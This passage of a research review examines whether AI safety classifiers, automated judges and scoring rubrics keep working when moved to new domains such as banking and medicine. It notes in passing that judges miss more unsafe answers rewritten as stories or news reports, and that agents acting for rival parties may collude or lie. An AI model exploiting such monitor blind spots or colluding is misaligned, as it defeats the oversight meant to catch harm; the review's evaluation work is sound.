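| ShieldGemma | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.35 | 32.8% |

Some of the low recall is unsurprising. More than 2,000 of the unsafe labels are for irrelevance or prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). The requests labelled irrelevant include a question about quitting a job, which a public chatbot has no reason to refuse. For prompt injection, Meta, which makes Llama Guard, offers a separate model that the study didn't test. But recall was also low for other harms. With its own taxonomy, Llama Guard 3 caught 32% of the requests for financial advice and transactions, and ShieldGemma caught almost none.

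Adding categories seemed to help ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged 33% of ordinary queries, nearly the same rate as the 35% of unsafe inputs it caught. Its precision implies that it flagged only about 12% of the safe inputs from red-teaming. The new instructions probably made it more likely to flag financial questions in general.

All four classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the best classifiers a bank could use now. The study also didn't test a classifier trained on the Bloomberg taxonomy, which would have shown how much of the gap training can close. In *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for a narrower purpose at the Bank of New York. Its recall was 0.98, while commercial filters from OpenAI and Microsoft were precise but missed far more. But the team generated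 its data from its own taxonomy, so the 0.98 may be closer to an internal validation than to a result from real customers.

### A loss on familiar ground?

Gehrmann and colleagues also argue that the classifiers fail on harms they were supposed to cover. Their evidence is in F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.94 on its developer's test set but scored 0.34 on "social media headline risk", the category the researchers matched to violence, weapons, self-harm and similar entries. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55, and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58.

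The scores in each pair aren't directly comparable, because the lower ones count a flag only if the classifier also names the right category, and because F1 depends on the base rate. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.86 when 20% of the cases are unsafe and 0.26 when 1% are. Most of the loss is still real, though. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 26% of the headline risks even when any flag counted. With that recall, its F1 couldn't exceed 0.41 even if its precision were perfect.

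Some of the test inputs may not have been the kind the classifiers were designed to catch. One input that every classifier missed was "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?" An answer could embarrass a company, but the question isn't violent, hateful or criminal. The classifiers usually did flag inputs close to their original taxonomies, such as those about crime and racial discrimination. The researchers concede that definitions vary, but say this doesn't explain most of the drop. Judging by their examples, it may explain more than they acknowledge.

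### Three faults with different repairs

A classifier that misses a harm may have any of three faults. They are easy to confuse because all of them lower recall.

| Fault | At the bank | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The category is missing | The taxonomy has no entry for insider trading | Add an entry, and check that the classifier uses it |
| The name is the same but the meaning differs | "Advice" is acceptable with a disclaimer on the chatbot and forbidden at the bank | Rewrite the definition and label the cases again |
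| The category fits but the wording is unfamiliar | A customer describes fraud in accounting jargon | Add cases in that language, or use a model that understands it |

A change in what a category means is a form of concept shift, and more training on the old labels would only reinforce the wrong definition. This shift can cause false alarms as well as misses. For example, a financial analyst may need to ask whether a company has ever employed children, but a general taxonomy could treat the question as a violation. Privacy categories have the same problem, since an employer needs its staff's bank details to pay them, while a stranger on a forum has no legitimate reason to ask for them.

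Unfamiliar wording doesn't change the correct label, so the bank can rewrite a missed case in plain language and run the classifier again. If the classifier catches the new version, jargon was probably the problem. If it still misses a plain request to hide losses from investors, the bank should look at the taxonomy.

### Nineteen classifiers in eight domains

Broader tests have more mixed results than the Bloomberg study. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and human resources, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. They had language models with weak safety training write texts that broke each rule, then had those texts rewritten to comply. They ran 19 classifiers on the texts.

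Half of these cases are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67 out of 100. Only six of the 19 classifiers did better than that in finance. The best was the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian, with 90, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored between 46 and 52 in every domain, but tossing a coin would give about the same result, so its consistency isn't evidence of good transfer.

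However, the best classifiers did well in nearly every domain. Kang and colleagues report twelve sets of scores, because they split some domains, and the same six classifiers took the top six places in nine of them. All six also scored higher in finance than on social media messaging, where one would expect general classifiers to do well.

This seems to contradict the Bloomberg study because the two tested different kinds of financial harm. Poly-Guard's financial cases are about fraud, money laundering, insider trading and disinformation, much of which a general classifier can recognise as crime or deception. Many of Bloomberg's cases concerned advice or confidential information, which may be harmless outside finance. So a bank needs to know which financial harms were in a test before it can learn much from a good result "in finance".

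A newer version of a classifier may also cover less. On rules from the EU's AI Act, the second version of Llama Guard scored 48 out of 100, the third 37 and the fourth 5. On the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns, average F1 instead rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth. The score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, although hate speech slipped from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third and fourth versions. A bank that updated its classifier without retesting it could lose coverage.

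### Technical vocabulary

Measuring the effect of wording alone would require keeping the harm categories general and changing only the language. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *EXPGUARD*. Their harm categories are broad, such as fraud, privacy violations and unqualified professional advice. They collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. One prompt is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". A haircut in finance is a reduction in the value assigned to a risky asset, so the prompt is about making assets look safer than they are.

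The table compares F1 scores for prompts on six general benchmarks with those on the specialised test.

| Classifier | General benchmarks (average) | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | 48.1 | 14.1 |
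| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.5 |

Jargon doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle in itself, because WildGuard lost nothing and the defensive version of Aegis-Guard gained seven points. Missing categories are a more likely reason for the sharp drops in the last three, since a filter with no category for fraud will miss it in any vocabulary. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and base rate. WildGuard did worse on medical responses, where its F1 was 63, compared with 82 in finance and 83 in law.

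Training on technical language still helped. The researchers' own classifier scored 93 on the specialised prompts with specialised examples in its training data and 85 without them. The eight-point difference may overstate the benefit, because the same procedure produced the training and test cases. That procedure also discarded any case for which three labelling models didn't agree on a category, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

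The labels for medicine and law are less certain than those for finance. Several of the authors have worked in banking, and they checked the financial labels. Their agreement with those labels was high, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts, though it's easier to agree with an existing label than to arrive at the same one independently. No doctor or lawyer checked the labels for the other two fields. Choi and colleagues take the result in finance as support for the labels in medicine and law, which assumes that reliability in one field transfers to the others.

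### A self-harm classifier away from Reddit

A classifier can perform poorly in a new domain even when the category it detects involves no technical terms. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) used 40,000 Reddit posts to train a small classifier to detect self-harm. Posts from a forum about suicide served as the unsafe examples, and posts from a forum for teenagers as the safe ones. Recall was 96% and precision 98% on new posts from the same forums, but recall was 36% and precision 30% on 20,000 entries from language model logs.

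Precision fell because self-harm was rare in the logs. The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 entries concerned it. If the classifier had kept the recall and false positive rate it had on Reddit, its precision would have been about 20%, which is lower than the 30% it achieved. The real loss was in recall, the share of self-harm entries that the classifier caught.

The F1 score doesn't show that the classifier missed almost two thirds of the cases. Perfect transfer would have given an F1 of 32%, and the classifier's actual precision and recall give 33%. (The paper reports 16%, apparently because its calculation omits the 2 in the formula.)

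Zhang and Ren suspected that text written by machines was part of the problem, so they had another model paraphrase the Reddit posts. Recall fell to 70%, while precision stayed at 97%. But one of the two paraphrases they print omits the writer's remark about feeling alone, so some of the drop in recall may come from missing content rather than a different style. The classifier could also have learned a shortcut from the original training data, because two forums differ in much more than self-harm.

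They then retrained the classifier with log entries it had wrongly flagged. Recall on the logs rose to 93% and precision to 82%, with almost no loss on Reddit. It's odd that extra harmless examples helped the classifier find more self-harm. The new examples also came from the same source as the test, so a trial on another company's logs would be more convincing. Still, if the improvement holds up, a bank could repair a poor classifier quite cheaply with its own conversations.

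### Classifiers that read the rules

Some of the best evidence for transfer comes from a classifier without a fixed taxonomy. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained PolicyGuard-4B to read a written rule and a record of an AI agent's actions on a website, then decide whether the agent broke the rule. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without an earlier confirmation step.

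Researchers trained a model on four kinds of website and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the kinds of site the model had trained on and 90.8% on the kinds left out, with a low of 90.2%. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models scored between 42% and 58% on the same benchmark, where never reporting a violation would score about 58%.

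The sites were close neighbours: a forum, a map, a code-hosting service, a shop and the shop's administration pages. Language models also wrote the rules and most of the labels. People who relabelled 287 of the cases matched the original labels 89.8% of the time, less often than the classifier did. The classifier may have partly learned patterns specific to the model that did the labelling, which would carry over to a fifth website because the same model labelled that one too.

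PolicyGuard-4B did much worse when the task changed. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured its F1 at 88 on its own benchmark and 72 on DynaBench, which also supplies a policy with each case. Its F1 fell to 7 on ATBench, a collection of long records of agents using tools. Success on an unfamiliar website evidently did not guarantee success with a different kind of record and a different question about it.

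Pham and colleagues tried to make one small classifier work on prompts, answers, conversations, and records of one or several agents. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in these formats and trained the classifier to treat versions of the same case alike.

The starting model had an F1 of only 10 on ATBench and 4 on PolicyGuard's benchmark, while DynaGuard-4B, a rival classifier, scored 60 and 59. After training, it scored 66 and 65, and 75 on DynaBench. Its scores vary much less across benchmarks than PolicyGuard-4B's. However, flagging every case in PolicyGuard's benchmark would already give an F1 of about 60. The researchers also note that they tested new formats, not new domains.

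### Taxonomies of causes

Some taxonomies classify how a system fails instead of the harm it does, and several of these have spread well beyond their original field. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers teams of language models that work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups these types fall into: faults in system design, such as a missing rule for when to stop; poor coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input; and poor checking of results.

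*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. It classified 44.2% of the failures as design, 32.3% as coordination and 23.5% as checking. These add up to exactly 100%, which may mean that MAST covered every failure, or only that there was no "other" category.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to classify three failures of forecasting agents. The taxonomy's category for poor coordination covered agents that dropped a minority view under pressure from the others, and its category for poor checking covered an overconfident forecast that nobody had properly checked. The third failure, in which agents settled on the midpoint between their forecasts, did not fit any single category well.

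MAST also assumes that the agents are on the same side. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They wrote a new taxonomy of 20 failures, including collusion between buyers, which makes little sense within a single team. Some familiar failures also became ambiguous. If an agent wrongly tells a colleague that a document is missing, it would usually be a mistake, but a seller's agent may have a reason to lie, and an outsider can't tell which it was without the logs.

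The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann developed for aviation accidents, has been tried for much longer. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes its 18 categories, which are arranged on four levels. An investigator starts with the unsafe act, such as a pilot's bad decision, and works upwards to the conditions that made it more likely, then the supervision, then the organisation.

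Investigators have since applied HFACS to coal mines, ships, building sites, chemical plants and railways, according to *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths*. In health care, *Human Error Analysis and Modeling of Medication-Related Adverse Events in Taiwan* applied it to medication errors, and *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* applied it to radiotherapy incident reports.

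Researchers often had to change the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to use it in other fields. "Crew resource management" is an aviation term, so a version for chemical storage avoids the unfamiliar wording and treats the problem as one of communication and coordination. Reinach and Viale added a missing category, "outside factors", according to *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data*. *Risk Factors Identification of Unsafe Acts in Deep Coal Mine Workers* mentions further versions for small chemical companies, passenger ships and public health. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* used a health care version together with four other frameworks to analyse the loss of central monitoring data in a heart intensive care unit, which suggests that HFACS alone wasn't enough.

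Popularity is weak evidence of reliability, though. Two investigators may both like HFACS and still disagree about whether a nurse gave the wrong dose because of a bad decision or a slip in a practised skill. Agreement also gets harder as the categories get finer. If two people choose the same level for 90% of incidents, and the same category for 70% of those, they agree on the category for only 63% of all incidents. A hospital that wants to compare its accidents with an airline's would first need several people to classify the same reports independently, to check how often they agree.

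### What the successes have in common

In most of the successful cases, the definition of a failure either stayed the same or was supplied in writing with each case. A prompt that describes fraud in accounting terms is still about fraud, which may be why WildGuard handled technical vocabulary so well. PolicyGuard-4B could judge an unfamiliar website because its input included the rule. HFACS needed human adaptation, but failing to communicate is much the same problem in a cockpit as in a chemical store.

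A written definition only helps if the classifier uses it. Bloomberg's researchers also added definitions to the instructions, but this helped little, and they suspect that training had tied each classifier to its own taxonomy. PolicyGuard-4B was trained on about 2,200 rules, so memorising one list wouldn't have helped it much. Special training may not be necessary, since Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model, got 91% right on PolicyGuard's benchmark when Wen and colleagues simply gave it the rules. A bank could reasonably try giving its policy to a strong general model before training a classifier.

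The rules in that benchmark were unusually easy to check, however, because each contained a single constraint and the record usually showed whether the agent had obeyed it. A rule that advice must suit the customer is much harder to apply, because the conversation may not mention the customer's savings or plans. Judging an answer can also require knowing the question. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of an answer that merely praises a company, which seems harmless on its own but not when the user had asked which accounting firm would help to avoid audits.

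Broad categories also transfer partly because they are vague. "Inadequate checking" could describe a failure in almost any organisation, but a bank couldn't use it to decide whether to fix its mortgage calculator or retrain its staff. The Bloomberg taxonomy lists particular offences, which makes it more useful to a broker but leaves little that a hospital could reuse.

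## Do rubrics and automated judges work on new material?

Once a bank has a list of harms, it still has to decide what makes an answer unsafe and who or what will apply that standard. Two benchmarks can give the same model different results because their questions differ or because their scoring does. Both varied in Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks, so it was hard to tell which was responsible. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the two by scoring each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scoring procedure.

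### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model plus its instructions, rubric, scale and threshold. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. A difference between two scorers on the same prompts therefore can't come from chance variation in the models' answers.

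| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe score on its own prompts | Unsafe score on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts | Standard deviation across prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| HEx-PHI | Help that violates a written policy, rated 1 to 5 | 2.5 out of 5 | 0.29 | 0.090 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.139 |
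| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.142 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 | Not given |

One scorer thus rated 12% of a set of answers unsafe, while another rated 97% of the same set unsafe. A benchmark's usual score is also a poor guide to how strict its scorer is. StrongREJECT's scorer gave a higher figure than HarmEval's on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, although the benchmarks' usual scores (0.21 for StrongREJECT and 0.57 for HarmEval) suggest that HarmEval's scorer is much stricter.

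Changing the scorer generally affected a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation of that rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. The first figure appears to exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which flags almost everything and would have made the figure much larger. The evidence isn't strong, though. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell themselves call the comparison suggestive. The difference was greatest for models altered to stop them refusing or to specialise in a field such as finance.

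Rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. One of Google's Gemma models was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model's position spanned nine places, and another finance model and a medical model each spanned six. The models in the middle may have similar scores, so that a small change reorders them. But a bank choosing between specialised models is quite likely to be choosing among these middle-ranked ones.

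### Why strict rubrics were steadier

JailbreakBench's scorer varied least between prompt sets, followed by HEx-PHI's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. A judge can look for a specific harmful detail in almost any answer. But to decide whether an answer "raises an ethical concern", it must also decide how much concern is enough, and that may depend on the kind of answers it is scoring.

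Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a scorer that flags few answers has less room to vary. Arithmetic can't explain all of it, because StrongREJECT's scorer also gave a low score on its own prompts but varied two and a half times as much as JailbreakBench's.

A scorer can be consistent and still be wrong. At the bank, a scorer that fails only responses with specific harmful details could consistently pass a friendly recommendation to put the rent money into shares, because nothing in it would look harmful on a public chatbot.

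The study can't separate the effect of a scorer's judge model from the effect of its rubric, scale or threshold. Three of the scorers share a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but their scores for the ForbiddenQuestions answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, so instructions, scales and thresholds also affect the result. However, the lowest and highest scores, 0.12 and 0.97, came from scorers with other judge models, and the judge model that produced the 0.97 is small and old, so differences in rubrics may not explain the whole range.

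The choice of prompts also affected how much the scorers agreed. Agreement was highest on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose designers had looked for requests with a specific, achievable answer, and lowest on HarmEval, whose prompts a filter had selected for toxic language. A toxic request can lead to a long, hedging answer that is neither a refusal nor much help, and scorers disagree on how to rate such answers.

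### Fraud is easier to agree on than privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the benchmarks one harm at a time. To test convergent validity, they calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank the models on the same harm. They then calculated how similarly a single benchmark ranks the models on that harm and on others. If a benchmark's privacy ranking is more like its own fraud ranking than like another benchmark's privacy ranking, the rankings depend more on the benchmark than on the harm.

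| Harm | Rank correlation between benchmarks, same harm | Rank correlation within a benchmark, different harms |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

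In four of the ten categories, the correlation was higher between benchmarks than within one, but in three of those four the difference was less than 0.01. With 13 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.45 to 0.94, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. The drops for hate, political campaigning and privacy are much more convincing, because the same 13 models produced correlations of about 0.7 within a benchmark and 0.39 or less between benchmarks.

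The answers scorers disagreed on most were often explanations. Given a question about how data breaches expose private information, one scorer may penalise any substantial explanation, while another may penalise only step-by-step help. Scorers also disagreed on refusals that went on to discuss the subject. The categories shared only a label, so the privacy prompts in two benchmarks may also have covered different things.

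*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judge models on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found the judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated harms. Financial advice belongs in that group, so a bank should probably expect its judges to disagree more about it than about bomb recipes.

### How often judges agree with people

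Disagreement between scorers doesn't show which of them is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, either directly or using one of four established attack methods. People rated answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with the labellers 95% of the time about whether an answer was harmful.

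The judges were right 53% or 57% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures). In the main comparison, half of the answers were harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Accuracy changed with each of the following:

- **The model that wrote the answer:** HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of a Llama model's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.
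- **The attack method:** another judge's AUC on the Llama model's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, too low for a different threshold to help.
- **The harm:** accuracy differed between harm categories and even more between individual requests. On the 41 easiest requests it averaged 70%, though the researchers picked those requests by their accuracy, which makes the figure somewhat flattering.

The result for HarmBench's judge is especially striking because the requests came from its own benchmark. Only the answers were new.

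These figures describe a very unusual sample, however. Labelling every answer would have cost too much, so people saw only answers that another judge, from StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Most of those flags were wrong. Only 1,437 of the labelled answers, or 22%, were harmful according to the human labels. (The paper prints 78%, but it also reports that the labels became rarer from 1 to 5, which wouldn't be possible if 78% of them were 3 or higher.)

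Suppose models write 10,000 answers and the first judge flags 2,000. A second judge is right about half of the flagged answers and correctly passes the other 8,000, which are mostly plain refusals. Its accuracy is 50% on the flagged answers, the only ones labelled, but 90% on all 10,000. This is range restriction again, as in employment testing. The study also can't estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because nobody checked the answers it didn't flag.

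The low accuracy still matters when attacks are measured by counting flagged answers, because each wrong flag is counted as a successful attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. For a bank with ordinary customers, *A Coin Flip for Safety* is better evidence that judges struggle with doubtful cases than that they are generally useless.

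Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they made the same mistakes. A judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17% when the other three were all wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

### When only the style changes

Judges can also fail on content they handled correctly before when its format changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were safe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers that each judge missed.

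| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

There were only 50 unsafe answers, so each one accounts for two percentage points. The changes for bulleted lists are therefore negligible, and WildGuard's ten-point rise is five answers. The 24-point rise for HarmBench's judge is 12 answers, too many to attribute to a few odd cases. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more harm in stories, but the share of safe answers it wrongly flagged rose from 12% to 18%.

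The judges' ranking by overall accuracy was the same in all four styles. A buyer could have used the original answers to choose a judge, but not to predict how much harm it would miss. A bank could repeat this test with little effort by rewriting a few dozen labelled answers in the friendly, explanatory style of its own assistant.

### General and case-specific criteria

A rubric can use the same criteria for every answer or separate criteria for each case. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts a general criterion, "include all relevant clinical facts", with a specific one that requires the right dose of paracetamol for a user who weighs 50 kilograms. The general criterion fits any medical question, but the judge has to work out which facts are relevant. The specific one leaves the judge much less to decide, but an expert has to write a new one for each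 case.

The best-known example of the case-specific approach is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for errors, and an answer's score is

points for the criteria it meets / maximum possible positive points

HealthBench also has 34 general "consensus" criteria that recur in many conversations, so researchers can compare general and question-specific criteria on the same answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries met 91% of the general criteria for accuracy and completeness but 43% of the question-specific ones.

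The difference was in accuracy as well as thoroughness. One general criterion requires an answer to be free of factual errors, and 93% of the summaries passed it. For many questions, physicians had also named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid. Of the summaries that passed the general criterion and had such a claim in their rubric, 28% apparently made the claim. A judge seems prone to answering "none" to a general question about errors, perhaps because the question doesn't specify which error to look for.

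The 43% is harder to interpret because some of the low score may come from reusing HealthBench's rubrics on a shorter kind of text. The rubrics were written for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than search summaries, and most of the lost points were for missing content. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length.

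Agnoli and colleagues also relied on a judge, GPT-4.1, that had been compared with physicians only on the 34 general criteria. Two other studies suggest that good judges can also apply specific criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics for professional questions, the better judges agreed with experts (kappa 0.60) about as much as two experts agreed with each other (0.59). In a Japanese version of HealthBench, the chosen judge had an F1 of 0.85 against physicians' settled verdicts, while individual physicians had 0.76 against each other. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because discussion had already removed some mistakes from the settled verdicts.

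Clearer wording may not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments on the general criteria in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The criterion they were applying explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation depended on the particular case. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This is another reason to record more about the customer in each test case, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

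### The same rubric in another country

Even a specific, well-written criterion can become wrong when the setting changes. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had a language model assess whether HealthBench suits Japan. The model classified 82% of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39% of the rubrics. A question about chest pain can come up in any country, for example, but the correct emergency number and the available drugs vary.

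A follow-up, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), compared a plain machine translation of 79 of the conversations and their rubrics with a version that physicians had adapted to Japan. Across 18 models, the average score was only 0.027 higher on the adapted version, and about 91% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Someone who looked only at the ranking could conclude that translation was good enough.

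Individual verdicts were much less stable. The researchers graded the same answers under both versions of the rubric in 44 cases where the conversation was identical. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they graded an unchanged criterion twice. The figure was 25.5% for criteria adapted specifically to Japan. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated rubric gave nine points for recommending a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 answers earned those points, but 48 did under the Japanese rubric, which specified 119 instead.

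These mistakes also affected some models more than others. All five commercial models scored between 0.045 and 0.078 higher after the adaptation, while several open models scored the same or slightly lower. The translated rubric therefore understated the lead of the strongest models, possibly because they knew more about Japanese health care and got no credit for it.

More than a third of the faults that the physicians corrected were already in HealthBench, so not all of the change was due to Japan. One criterion deducted eight points for good first aid advice. A bank that adapts somebody else's rubric may also find ordinary mistakes in it.

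### Can a language model write the rubric?

Since expert-written criteria are expensive, a bank might ask a language model to write criteria instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which replacing machine-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* found that scores from one model's rubrics correlated moderately with experts' scores, but revising answers to satisfy those rubrics didn't improve the experts' scores. The rubrics probably rewarded features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good.

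Machine revision has also had mixed results. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without any human labels made the judges agree more with each other but not with people. The Japanese project did better by starting from an expert rubric and having specialists check every change. They accepted the language model's proposal for 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. The model was good at replacing names and guidelines, but the physicians had to adjust the points and remove unnecessary criteria. In one case the model named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. A bank's compliance staff would have to watch for the same kind of mistake, since a criterion that cites a local regulator can look correct even if the rule doesn't exist.

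### Essay scoring on new questions

Researchers have studied automated essay scoring for much longer than automated safety judges, and it has the same transfer problem. When a testing company sets a new question, a scorer trained on essays about teamwork may have to mark essays about advertising under the same rubric.

Early results were encouraging. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) tested the scoring program e-rater on large samples of GRE and TOEFL essays, comparing a single scoring model for all questions with a separate model for each. The differences were small, and both approaches did adequately compared with human markers.

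*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a language model trained on 480 TOEFL essays that answered two questions. Given 12,100 essays on eight new questions, the model put 78% in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official markers, compared with the 54% it would have matched by calling every essay medium. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70. It was 0.83 on the original questions, but on a finer scale, so the difference doesn't show how much agreement fell on the new questions. Accuracy was about the same for all eight questions and no better for those that resembled the training questions.

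The new writers caused more problems than the new questions. Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. Gayed treats this as a bias, but it could partly reflect real differences in quality within a band, which the public data don't show because they omit exact scores. For example, 61% of German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays may also have been closer to the top of the medium band. Checking this would require the official markers' exact scores.

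*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained for a single question tend to be more accurate than models that work across questions, but are often more biased with respect to students' economic status. Training on a wider variety of questions may be the most useful way to improve scoring on new ones. *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training* (Bexte, Ding and Horbach) reports that this substantially improved accuracy on unseen questions, especially as the number of training questions grew. A bank that fine-tunes a judge might therefore do better with 50 examples from each of ten products than with 500 about mortgages.

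In all of these studies the rubric stayed roughly the same. Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) also changed the rubric in *When Rubrics Change*, using 500 school essays that people had marked on six aspects of critical thinking. They trained a small model on some of the aspects and gave it the written rubric for another. When both the essays and the rubric were new, the model's F1, averaged over the five levels of the scale, was 0.35. It rose to 0.43 when the model had already seen the same essays marked under other rubrics. GPT-5, without any training on the task, reached 0.45. The low scores for every model suggest that the difficulty of the marking task is part of the problem, so the results don't show how much comes from the change of rubric.

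A written rubric can also leave out what the markers had in mind. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges came closest to human raters when the rubric described something visible in the text. They did worse when a level seemed to depend on comparing the essay with those of a certain population, such as people learning English. A teacher who has read hundreds of those essays knows what "good" means for a learner, but the rubric doesn't tell the judge. The study couldn't rule out other causes, including a general tendency to avoid giving top marks. But a bank's rubric could easily have the same gap if "high" risk means high for a retail customer and the compliance staff all know this but haven't written it down.

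## Can a rater pool be reused in another field?

The bank could hire the chatbot company's crowdworkers to produce reference labels for its own assistant's conversations. They would cost less than financial advisers and have experience rating safety. But they might not notice that an answer about pension transfers is wrong, or they might notice and not think it serious. Training could fix the first problem, but the second is a disagreement about standards, and somebody at the bank has to decide whose standard to use.

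### Crowdworkers and safety experts

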